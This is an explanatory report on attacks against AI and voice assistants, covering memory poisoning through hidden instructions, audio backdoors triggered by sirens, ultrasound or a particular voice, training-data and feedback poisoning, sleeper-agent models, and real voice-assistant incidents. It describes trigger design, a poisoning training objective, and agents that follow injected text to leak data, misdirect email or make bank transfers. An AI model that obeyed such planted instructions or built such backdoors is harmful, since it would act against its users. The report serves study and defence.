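Many assistants save notes about the user and read them in later conversations. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), a study of attacks on Google's Gemini, describes how an attacker can use these notes to influence those conversations. A hidden instruction in the current conversation makes Gemini save a note under "Saved Info". In the study's example, the note is an instruction to always recommend investing in a particular Kickstarter project. Gemini would then read that note in separate sessions, without further action by the attacker.

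Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested a version called GhostWriter. The attacker sends an email or calendar invitation that contains, for example, a false new address for one of the user's colleagues. The agent saves this as part of its normal work. When the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the agent uses the saved address and so sends the message to the attacker. Torres and colleagues tried 16 scenarios on five memory systems, each with four language models. The agents saved the malicious content about 98% of the time, and the saved content later changed their behaviour about 60% of the time. Two of the memory systems rewrote messages before saving them, which sometimes removed the malicious part.

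None of these trials used sound. Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, did compare different formats. They hid an instruction to remember a harmful rule in ordinary quiz material, then gave the material to two agents, OpenClaw and Claude Code. The agents saved the rule at these rates:

| Format | OpenClaw | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 99.4% | 91.4% |
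| PDF | 67.2% | 61.9% |
| Image | 54.5% | 47.5% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that plain text works best because it goes straight into the agent's working context. An image or PDF needs a separate reading step, where the system is more likely to mark the content as untrusted. A sound file attached to a message might go through a similar step. But a voice assistant normally treats speech picked up by its microphone as the user's own request, so the image results may understate the risk from live sound.

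Across all formats, OpenClaw saved the rule 73.7% of the time and Claude Code 66.9%. In new sessions, the rule caused a leak of private information 55.5% of the time on OpenClaw and 81.7% on Claude Code. Claude Code's leak rate is higher than its saving rate, so the leak rates presumably cover only sessions that began with the rule already in memory. If so, the whole attack would work about 41% of the time on OpenClaw and 55% on Claude Code.

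Other studies of text and documents found similar weaknesses. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted false memories about the user through documents, web pages and code repositories. An assistant running on GPT-5.5 saved them up to 99.8% of the time. Assistants that retrieved such a memory took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of tests, depending on the model. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) also measures whether the agent's visible reply reveals that it has saved something, because a user who sees the new memory can delete it. Microsoft (2026) found companies already planting memories for advertising, through "Summarize with AI" buttons whose links tell the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

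Direct evidence for sound is scarce. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, an October 2026 survey of agents built on audio-language models, reports that researchers have rarely evaluated memory poisoning in them. AudioHijack comes close to direct evidence, because a tool that saves a memory would need the same kind of command as the tools AudioHijack misused. Memory poisoning through sound is therefore plausible, but the recording would have to make the system save the exact note, and the system would have to retrieve that note later and act on it.

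### Screening what an agent remembers

Torres and colleagues propose screening memories both when the agent saves them and when it retrieves them. In the middle of their three saving policies, a language model scores each candidate memory from 0 to 1 on four scales. Simple arithmetic then decides whether to keep it:

usefulness = 0.6 × future use + 0.4 × reliability, which must be above 0.4

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin), which must be below 0.6

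An instruction has a type score of 1.0 and an untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2, so an instruction from such an email has a vulnerability of 0.8 and the policy rejects it. Contact details have a type score of only 0.1, so a false address from the same email has a vulnerability of 0.08. If the scoring model rates the address as essential for future work, its usefulness is at least 0.6 even with the lowest reliability score, and the policy would save it. A false address saved this way is the central example of the GhostWriter attack. The strictest policy suits this case better because it checks specifically whether a memory could redirect messages.

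The policy gives a user's statement an origin score of 1.0, which reduces the vulnerability to zero regardless of the statement's content. If a voice assistant labels everything its microphone picks up as the user's speech, a hidden command would also get this score. The screening would work only if the assistant first established who was speaking.

Prevention matters because the damage is hard to limit later. Huang and colleagues found that a warning in the agent's instructions often stopped it from saving the harmful rule, but gave little protection once the rule was in memory, so somebody then has to find the entry and delete it.

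### How a backdoor works

Training is the only one of these routes that changes the weights of an ordinary deployed model. A typical backdoor attack on a speech system has five steps:

1. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a short tone, and an output, such as the word "left".
2. The attacker adds the trigger to a small share of the training recordings and labels them all "left".
3. The developer trains the model on these recordings along with the ordinary ones.
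4. The model learns to recognise normal speech, and also to output "left" whenever the trigger is present.
5. After release, someone plays the trigger.

Training tries to minimise

(1 − ρ) · average of ℓ(f(x), y) + ρ · average of ℓ(f(x + g), y*)

where ρ is the poisoned share of the data, g the trigger, y the correct label, y* the attacker's label and ℓ the error. The model can make both terms small at once, because it can detect whether g is present. It therefore performs well on ordinary test recordings, and a developer who tests only those has no reason to suspect anything.

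A backdoor attacker decides in advance what the model will learn, so the trigger can be much simpler than an adversarial example. Finding an adversarial example takes a careful search because it has to exploit patterns the model has already learned.

### Ultrasound and watermarks as triggers

Koffas and colleagues (2022), in *Can You Hear It?*, used an ultrasonic signal as the trigger so that people would not hear it. Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, object that the signal had to play at the start of the recording, which is hard to arrange in a real room. A device that stores 16,000 samples a second also can't represent frequencies above 8 kHz, so the trigger would reach the model only if the microphone created an audible copy of it, as in the ultrasound attacks described earlier.

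Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bloodroot*, compared an ultrasonic trigger with an audio watermark, a faint pattern that normally proves who owns a recording. Watermarks suit this purpose because engineers design them to be hard to hear and to survive compression and noise. The attacker in this study could alter 1% of the training recordings and their labels, but had no access to the training code or the finished model. The targets were small systems that recognise single keywords or identify speakers. These were the success rates, including one test in which a filter removed everything above 3,800 Hz:

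| Trigger | Without filter, all tests | One keyword test, no filter | Same test, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic | 86% to 98% | 97% | 1% |
| Watermark | 90% to 99% | 95% | 45% |
| Watermark adjusted for the attack | 90% to 99% | 94% | 53% |

The ultrasonic figures may be weak evidence about triggers that people can't hear. *Bloodroot* reports that its ultrasonic version caused noticeable distortion, and speech collections of this kind usually store 16,000 samples a second, so the rebuilt trigger probably contained audible frequencies. The evidence that the watermarks were hard to hear is indirect, because it comes from PESQ scores of 3.0 to 3.4 rather than a listening test.

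### Everyday sounds as triggers

Yun and colleagues describe an attack at a different point in the supply chain, where the attacker downloads a public speech model, adds a backdoor and publishes the altered copy for other developers to adapt. The attacker doesn't need the original training data, only about 115 hours of other speech.

The altered model has to behave normally until it receives the trigger, for example a siren. The attacker therefore minimises

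1,000 · L_back + L_benign

L_benign keeps the model's internal representations of ordinary speech useful. L_back pushes its representation of any recording with a siren towards one fixed list of numbers. These recordings then become nearly indistinguishable inside the model, so whatever the developer builds on top of it has little information to tell them apart.

After a developer adapted the altered model to transcription, it got 11.4% of words wrong on ordinary speech, the same as an unaltered model. With a siren in the recording, it got 98.4% wrong, compared with 14.4% for the unaltered model. The attack also disrupted eight other tasks, including speaker identification and translation. The attacker can't force a chosen output because they don't know what task the developer will train the model for.

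This backdoor also worked through the air. Yun and colleagues played 204 speech recordings from one loudspeaker and the siren from another, each a metre from the microphone. The altered model got 82.7% of words wrong and the unaltered one 24.8%, so noise from the siren explains only some of the errors. The siren was about as loud as the speech, so anyone in the room would hear it, but they might well take it for a passing ambulance.

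A trigger can also be a sequence. One altered model got 81.9% of words wrong when a beep came before a dog's bark, but only 12.5% when the bark came first. Either sound alone had little effect. A sequence like this is unlikely to occur by accident, and a tester is unlikely to discover it.

### A person's voice as the trigger

In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) described a backdoor that activates when a particular person speaks in their ordinary voice. The attacker must control the model's fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts an existing model, but doesn't need to play anything once the model is in use.

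The method first trains the model to tell speakers apart while continuing to train it on transcription. It then trains the model on recordings of the target person with altered transcripts, along with correctly transcribed recordings of other people. In the main experiment, the target was the actor Judi Dench and the altered transcript was always "I am hacked".

Whisper's medium-sized model produced that sentence for 90.2% of new recordings of Dench and 1.7% of recordings of other people. For Parakeet, a recogniser from Nvidia, the figures were 97.0% and 0%. Krčo and colleagues emphasise that this took only two minutes of real speech, but they also used 18 minutes of speech from a voice-cloning program. Without the cloned speech, the success rate on Whisper fell to 72.6%. With it, the rate for four other actors averaged between 49.9% and 67.7%. People who sound like the target can also set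 off the backdoor, which in one case activated for 10.9% of recordings from the most similar voices.

The backdoor also made Whisper less accurate. On one collection of ordinary speech, its word error rate rose from 6.7% to 13.2%, which a careful developer might notice.

In another version, Whisper transcribed Dench's words correctly but added an instruction to transfer $5,000, which it did for 93.2% of her recordings. The researchers then passed the transcripts to language-model agents with access to a simulated bank. When the instruction was present, the rate at which agents made the transfer ranged from 47.9% (Claude Haiku) to 82.3% (Claude Opus). Multiplying the two rates suggests that roughly 45% to 77% of her recordings would lead to a transfer. The agents themselves had no backdoor, and they received the instruction as part of what appeared to be the user's message.

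None of these backdoor experiments used a gesture as the trigger. The training method could in principle link any recurring pattern to an output, including a movement, but experiments with sirens and voices don't show how reliably a camera system would learn to respond to a gesture.

### What an outsider could put into training data

Someone with only a loudspeaker could still influence a future version of a model if the developer trains it on recordings from the product. However, a backdoor usually depends on wrong labels, and the developer decides how to transcribe the recordings. An attacker might get around this if the transcription is automatic. Krčo and colleagues, like many developers, used one recogniser to write the transcripts from which another model learned. An adversarial recording that misled the first recogniser could put a wrong transcript into the second model's training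 data, giving a single error a lasting effect, but none of the experiments here tested this.

The amount of data an attacker must poison is another obstacle. The *Bloodroot* attack poisoned 1% of the training recordings, and its success rate fell to about 50% when only 0.5% were poisoned. *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (Huang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) poisoned at least 10%. One per cent of Whisper's training speech would be about 6,800 hours, far more than an outsider could easily contribute.

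Research on text suggests that the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every model, although the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish when they encountered a trigger. If speech models behaved the same way, 250 half-minute recordings, or about two hours of sound, might be enough. But the study covers only text, and making a model produce gibberish is easier than making it produce a chosen command.

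An outsider also has to get the material into the collection. Carlini and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, found a cheap way to do this for collections that list web addresses instead of storing the files. An attacker can buy expired addresses and supply different content to anyone who downloads the collection later.

An attacker could also use user feedback to affect a model, because developers train models to prefer answers that people rate highly. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2024) studied a malicious rater who adds a secret word to harmful requests and then prefers the answers that comply. The trained model learns to comply with harmful requests that contain the word. This attack again uses text, and the attacker is one of the people whose ratings the developer has chosen to use. An ordinary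 user who clicks thumbs-up has less influence, and has none if the developer doesn't train on those ratings.

Filtering can't catch everything, because data may pass on a trait without mentioning it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same base model, or one very close to it. When a small training step shifts a model's weights, training an identical copy to imitate the changed model's output tends to shift the copy's weights in the same direction, whatever the output is about. An outsider would therefore need a model with the same base as the target, and a way to get its output into the developer's training data. These experiments used text and other simple data, not recorded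 speech or movement.

### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Further training can remove a backdoor, but the result depends on the model. Krčo and colleagues fine-tuned their altered models on clean speech. Afterward, the backdoor in Whisper activated at most 2.3% of the time, even when the clean data included no recordings of the target person. In Qwen2.5-Omni, an audio-language model, fine-tuning on one clean collection reduced the backdoor's average success rate only from 46.5% to 32.5%. Fine-tuning on correctly transcribed recordings of the target person reduced it to zero, but a developer would need to know whose voice triggers the backdoor.

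The siren backdoor survived the usual adaptation with 10 hours of transcribed speech. To weaken it substantially, Yun and colleagues had to retrain the whole model on at least 80 hours of speech, for about 13 times the usual training time. The word error rate with the siren then fell below 20%. Removing the parts of the network most involved in the backdoor lowered that rate less, from 98.4% to 37.3%, and doubled the error rate on ordinary speech.

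A developer may also reuse only one component of a poisoned system. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in a system made of an audio encoder, a language model and a connector between them. The trigger was a typewriter click as loud as the speech. They then kept the poisoned encoder and trained the other two parts on clean data. The backdoor stopped working for transcription, age and gender. For emotion recognition, it still made the system answer "angry" in 63.5% of cases, down from 93.7%. Some of these answers may have been ordinary mistakes, because the system identified emotions correctly only about two thirds of the time. Fortier and colleagues suggest that the emotion backdoor survived because one recording can plausibly express several emotions, so the clean labels contradicted the backdoor less strongly.

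Text models give another reason for caution. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. This behaviour persisted through standard safety training, especially in the largest models. Developers can train directly against a trigger they know about, but they have much less control over one they have never found. Similarly, retraining game agents against a known attack often left related weaknesses in place.

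### The routes compared

| Route | Access the attacker needs | How long it lasts | Evidence for sound or gesture | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | One manipulated input, usually designed with the model's weights | Until the conversation ends or the system drops the older turns | Demonstrations with sound, but no measured duration; no gesture test | Start a new conversation |
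| Output that returns as input | Control of one response, and someone who reuses the result | As long as the file, message or setting stays in use | Indirect, from tests of single responses | Correct or delete the output |
| Saved memory | One message or document that the agent reads | Until someone deletes or replaces the entry | Strong for text, weaker for images and PDFs; rarely tested with sound | Find and delete the entry |
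| Profile that updates in use | Repeated inputs that the system accepts | Until a reset, or until genuine inputs outweigh the false ones | A worked example only | Reset the profile |
| Poisoned training data | About 1% of the recordings and their labels in *Bloodroot* | As long as the model stays in use | Direct for sound, on small classifiers; no gesture test | Retrain on clean data |
| Altered model or fine-tuning | Control of the weights before release | Until the developer replaces the model or retrains it enough | Direct for sound, including playback at one metre; no gesture test | Use a trusted copy, or retrain extensively on clean speech |

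## Records from products in use

Voice assistants in people's homes have responded to commands that nobody in the room gave. In the best-documented cases, the command was ordinary, audible speech from a television.

### Broadcasts and advertisements

In January 2017, Jim Patton, a news anchor in San Diego, told viewers about a girl in Texas who had reportedly bought a $160 dollhouse and four pounds of cookies through Amazon's Alexa. Patton repeated the phrase "Alexa ordered me a dollhouse". According to ABC7 Chicago's *News report on accidental Amazon Alexa order sets off viewer devices* (2017), Alexa devices in viewers' homes then tried to order dollhouses too.

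The fact-checking site Snopes investigated in February 2017 and could not confirm that the broadcast had led to any orders. When its staff tried various requests on two devices, only the word "order" seemed to start a purchase, and Alexa then asked for confirmation. The broadcast may well have activated some devices, but the wave of dollhouse orders remains unconfirmed. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 34* still includes the story, along with reports of a Super Bowl advertisement that made Alexa devices play whale sounds.

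In April 2017, Burger King ran a television advertisement that deliberately triggered other people's devices. Kell (2017) reported in *Burger King’s New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission* that an actor in the advertisement asked, "Okay Google, what is the Whopper burger?" Google Home speakers answered from Wikipedia. Pranksters then edited the Wikipedia page to list "toenails" and "cyanide" among the ingredients, according to IBTimes UK's *Google blocks Burger King's new ad from hijacking voice-activated Google Home devices*. Anyone who could edit that page could therefore influence the answer without using sound.

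Google stopped its speakers from responding to the advertisement within hours, but they still answered people who asked the same question. Android Authority's *Burger King's new TV ad deliberately activates Google Home and Assistant* (2017) suggests that Google had registered the sound clip, as it does for its own advertisements.

Amazon also marks its advertisements so that Alexa ignores them, but this doesn't always seem to work. A British viewer complained that an advertisement containing the words "Alexa, re-order Purina cat food" had made their Echo Dot place an order. RTÉ reports that Amazon confirmed the order, which the customer had cancelled immediately. According to The Drum's *Amazon TV ad dodges ASA ban* (2018), the UK's advertising regulator allowed the advertisement in its first ruling on such a case.

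An unwanted response can also expose private information. In 2018, an Echo in the Portland, Oregon, area recorded a woman's private conversation and sent it to one of her contacts. Amazon issued a statement explaining the incident (Pullen, 2018, *Amazon Explains Why Woman's Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded*).

### How often speakers wake by accident

A smart speaker normally sends sound to its maker's servers only after it detects its wake word, such as "Alexa". In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) measured how often speakers wake without it. They played 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television series to speakers running four assistants, twice in the US and twice in the UK, for a total of 536 hours. To detect activations, they filmed the speakers' lights and checked network traffic and, for Amazon and Google, the recordings listed in users' accounts.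 They counted an activation as accidental if the subtitles did not contain the wake word.

The highest rate for a speaker was 0.95 accidental activations an hour, or nearly four during four hours of television. On some devices, one activation in ten lasted at least 10 seconds. Dubois and colleagues replaced their preliminary figures with these after improving their analysis.

Most accidental activations did not recur when the team played the same programme again. A single activation during an attack experiment could therefore also be accidental, so an experiment that counts one as a success needs a comparison with unaltered sound.

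Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, tested 11 speakers from eight manufacturers in a simulated living room by playing television, news and collections of recorded speech. They also searched a pronouncing dictionary for words that sound like each wake word and had a synthetic voice read them. They found accidental triggers for every speaker this way, and published more than 1,000 verified triggers. An attacker could use the same method without access to a model's weights, but people would hear the words.

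Neither study shows how often a speaker would carry out a command by accident, because a speaker that wakes does not necessarily carry out a command. Television dialogue differs from conversation at home, and Dubois and colleagues used newly reset speakers in a sound-insulated cabinet. Both studies date from 2020, and manufacturers can change the detection software, so these are not current rates.

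### What an attack would leave behind

Amazon can detect an attack that reaches many homes at once. Schönherr and colleagues found that a first-generation Echo compares sounds with 50 stored fingerprints, mostly of Amazon's own advertisements. Amazon's servers check a larger set. If a live broadcast wakes many devices at the same moment, Amazon detects the peak and tells them to stop. A sound played in one home would produce no such peak.

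The servers also recheck the wake word with a more powerful recogniser and cut off the recording within a second or two if they don't find it. This catches many mistakes, but it protects less against an ultrasonic attack that produces a clear wake word inside the microphone.

The same Echo scores each sound from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to the wake word. The threshold for waking is normally 0.57, but it drops to 0.43 while the device is playing music or in a call. The lower threshold presumably helps the device detect the wake word over the music, but it could also help an attacker who hides a wake word in a song.

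An attack on a single home might still leave a recording or transcript in the user's account, but the user would have to know to look for it. In 2020, Amazon and Google let users have their recordings deleted after 3 or 18 months, while Apple gave users no access to theirs. A user who found a strange entry could easily mistake it for another accidental activation.

Public reports have the same ambiguity. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that collects news of AI incidents. An AI-generated entry, *Eerie Unsolicited Alexa Interactions Spark Privacy Fears* (2024), describes reports by TikTok and Reddit users of whispered commands and unexplained conversations at midnight. Readers can't tell from posts like these whether the cause was an attack, a prank, a software fault or a misheard word.

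### Demonstrations recorded as incidents

NUIT, the attack that plays near-ultrasonic commands through ordinary loudspeakers, led to a public vulnerability entry in May 2023. *CVE-2023-33248* (2023), as listed in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, covers second- and third-generation Echo Dots running one version of Alexa's software. It states that "a substantial fraction" of commands between 16 and 22 kHz succeed, but gives no number.

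The fuller record, GCVE's *CVE-2023-33248* (2023), rates the severity at 7.6 out of 10. It links to the NUIT paper, a second study and demonstration code, but not to an Amazon advisory or fix. In January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment of "Exploitation: none". CISA's scale has a separate value for flaws with public demonstration code, and this record links to such code, so "none" may not reflect a careful review. The assessment also cannot rule out unreported attacks.

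The record also includes an automated forecast, which in May 2026 put the chance of exploitation at 0.66%. Such forecasts are based largely on attacks that network sensors detect, which would not include a sound played in somebody's kitchen.

Other listings can make the same flaw look like an active attack. inTheWild's *CVE-2023-33248* (2023) labels it an "exploit" with high confidence, but links to the demonstration code. "Exploit" here means a working method, whether or not a criminal has used it.

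The OECD's monitor also mixes demonstrations with cases of actual harm. Its entry *Amazon Alexa Vulnerability Enables Self-Issued Malicious Commands* (2022) describes a flaw that researchers at Royal Holloway, University of London, found. An attacker could make an Echo play a command through its own loudspeaker and then obey it. The entry states that the flaw "enabled privacy breaches, unauthorized purchases", but it records the researchers' discovery and identifies no victims.

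In May 2026, the monitor added an entry on AudioHijack, the attack that hides instructions for audio-language models in recordings. OECD's *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* classifies it as an "AI Incident". The AI-generated explanation for this classification cites "direct harm" but also describes the harm as "realized or highly plausible". The entry also refers to smart speakers and phones, which Chen and colleagues did not test. Someone counting the monitor's entries could therefore mistake a laboratory result for an attack on consumers.

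### How vendors responded

Chen and colleagues sent Microsoft and Mistral a description of the weakness and examples of the attack. CyberInsider reports that they did so before publication. Mistral did not reply to *IEEE Spectrum*'s request for comment.

In a statement, Microsoft thanked the researchers but pointed out that they had tested "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself". It added that it offers developers tools and guidance for building further protection into their applications (Christian, *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos*). Microsoft is right about the limits of the test, but it didn't announce a fix to the model in the statement, and it left much of the protection to developers who may not know about the attack.

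Amazon's responses to accidental activation have been more concrete. For example, asking for confirmation limits the harm from an unwanted purchase whether the command comes from a child, a television or an ultrasonic loudspeaker, although it helps less if the attacker can also give the confirmation.

### Searching for malicious use

A news search in late 2026 for "inaudible commands voice assistant attack in the wild" found no confirmed malicious use of hidden sound against a voice assistant. This is weak evidence that no attack has happened, because the search used only one phrase and did not fully cover incident databases or manufacturers' security advisories. The phrase did not mention gestures, and none of the incident and vulnerability entries described here involves one.

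The overview *Hey Siri, Are You Listening to the Music or Taking Orders?* (Kingsley, November 2026) identifies advertising as the documented real-world use of inaudible sound. Some phone apps listened for high-pitched signals, called beacons, that revealed which television programme was on or which shop the user had entered. In 2016, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission sent warning letters to 12 app developers whose apps appeared to contain code for detecting beacons. The following year, researchers found beacons in 4 of 35 shops in two European cities, and 234 Android apps that listened for them.

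The apps contained code written to detect the beacons, so the beacons did not fool a speech recogniser. But companies have used sounds of 18 to 20 kHz outside the laboratory, and investigators could find them by recording in shops and inspecting apps. A hidden command would be harder to find this way, since it might play only once and wouldn't need a special app on the victim's phone.

Kingsley also notes that the researchers who used a laser to send commands to microphones had seen no sign of malicious use, but doubts that this is conclusive. Doug Szajda, a computer scientist who studies these attacks, said in an undated University of Richmond article that attempts to trick commercial voice systems were still mainly proofs of concept.

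### Whether attackers have a reason to use hidden sound

Attackers may have easier options. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue from three case studies that people who attack machine-learning systems in practice use simple tactics. They want researchers to consider the resources an attack requires as well as whether it is possible. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the same group as finding no concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to get past a network intrusion detector. Intruders can seldom see such a detector's weights or query it, whereas anyone can download many audio-language models.

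An attacker can also produce an adversarial example without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could make random changes to a file and keep those that work best. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) cites more than 9,000 phishing sites that evaded a commercial detector as a sign that criminals are turning to adversarial techniques. The study used 100 of these pages, apparently the same 100 that the website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* offers for download. Whether the pages count as adversarial depends on the definition, so both papers can be right. The criminals evaded a learned system, but they used knowledge of web design rather than a calculated perturbation.

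Attacks on voice agents may become more common because the rewards have grown. A thief gains little by making a recogniser write the wrong word, but could gain much more by controlling an agent that can send email or make payments. Chen and colleagues argue that access to tools makes audio-language models attractive targets. Schneier on Security's *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023) adds that manipulating a model's input is much safer for the attacker than breaking into the computer that runs the model, and may be easier to repeat against many victims.

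But the same agents also read text, which is easier to manipulate. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* that malicious notifications on an Android phone could take over Google's Gemini. The companies that Microsoft caught planting memories in AI assistants, described in the previous section, also used ordinary text in links.

A higher reward therefore makes attacks more likely without necessarily making hidden sound the best choice. Suppose a successful attack is worth V to the attacker, and each method has a probability of success p and a cost c, which includes the risk of being caught. Sound is the better choice only if

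(p_sound − p_text) · V > c_sound − c_text

If sound costs more and is no more likely to work, no increase in V will make it the better choice. If it costs $990 more and is two percentage points more likely to work, it is the better choice once V exceeds $49,500.

Computing a short AudioHijack recording takes about half an hour. Expertise, a copy of the model or a closely related one, and a way to get the sound to the victim are harder to get. They may become easier to get as published code spreads, and text attacks may become less effective as developers improve their filters. Sound already has an advantage over text where an attacker can reach a microphone but not an inbox, or where an assistant treats every voice as its owner's.
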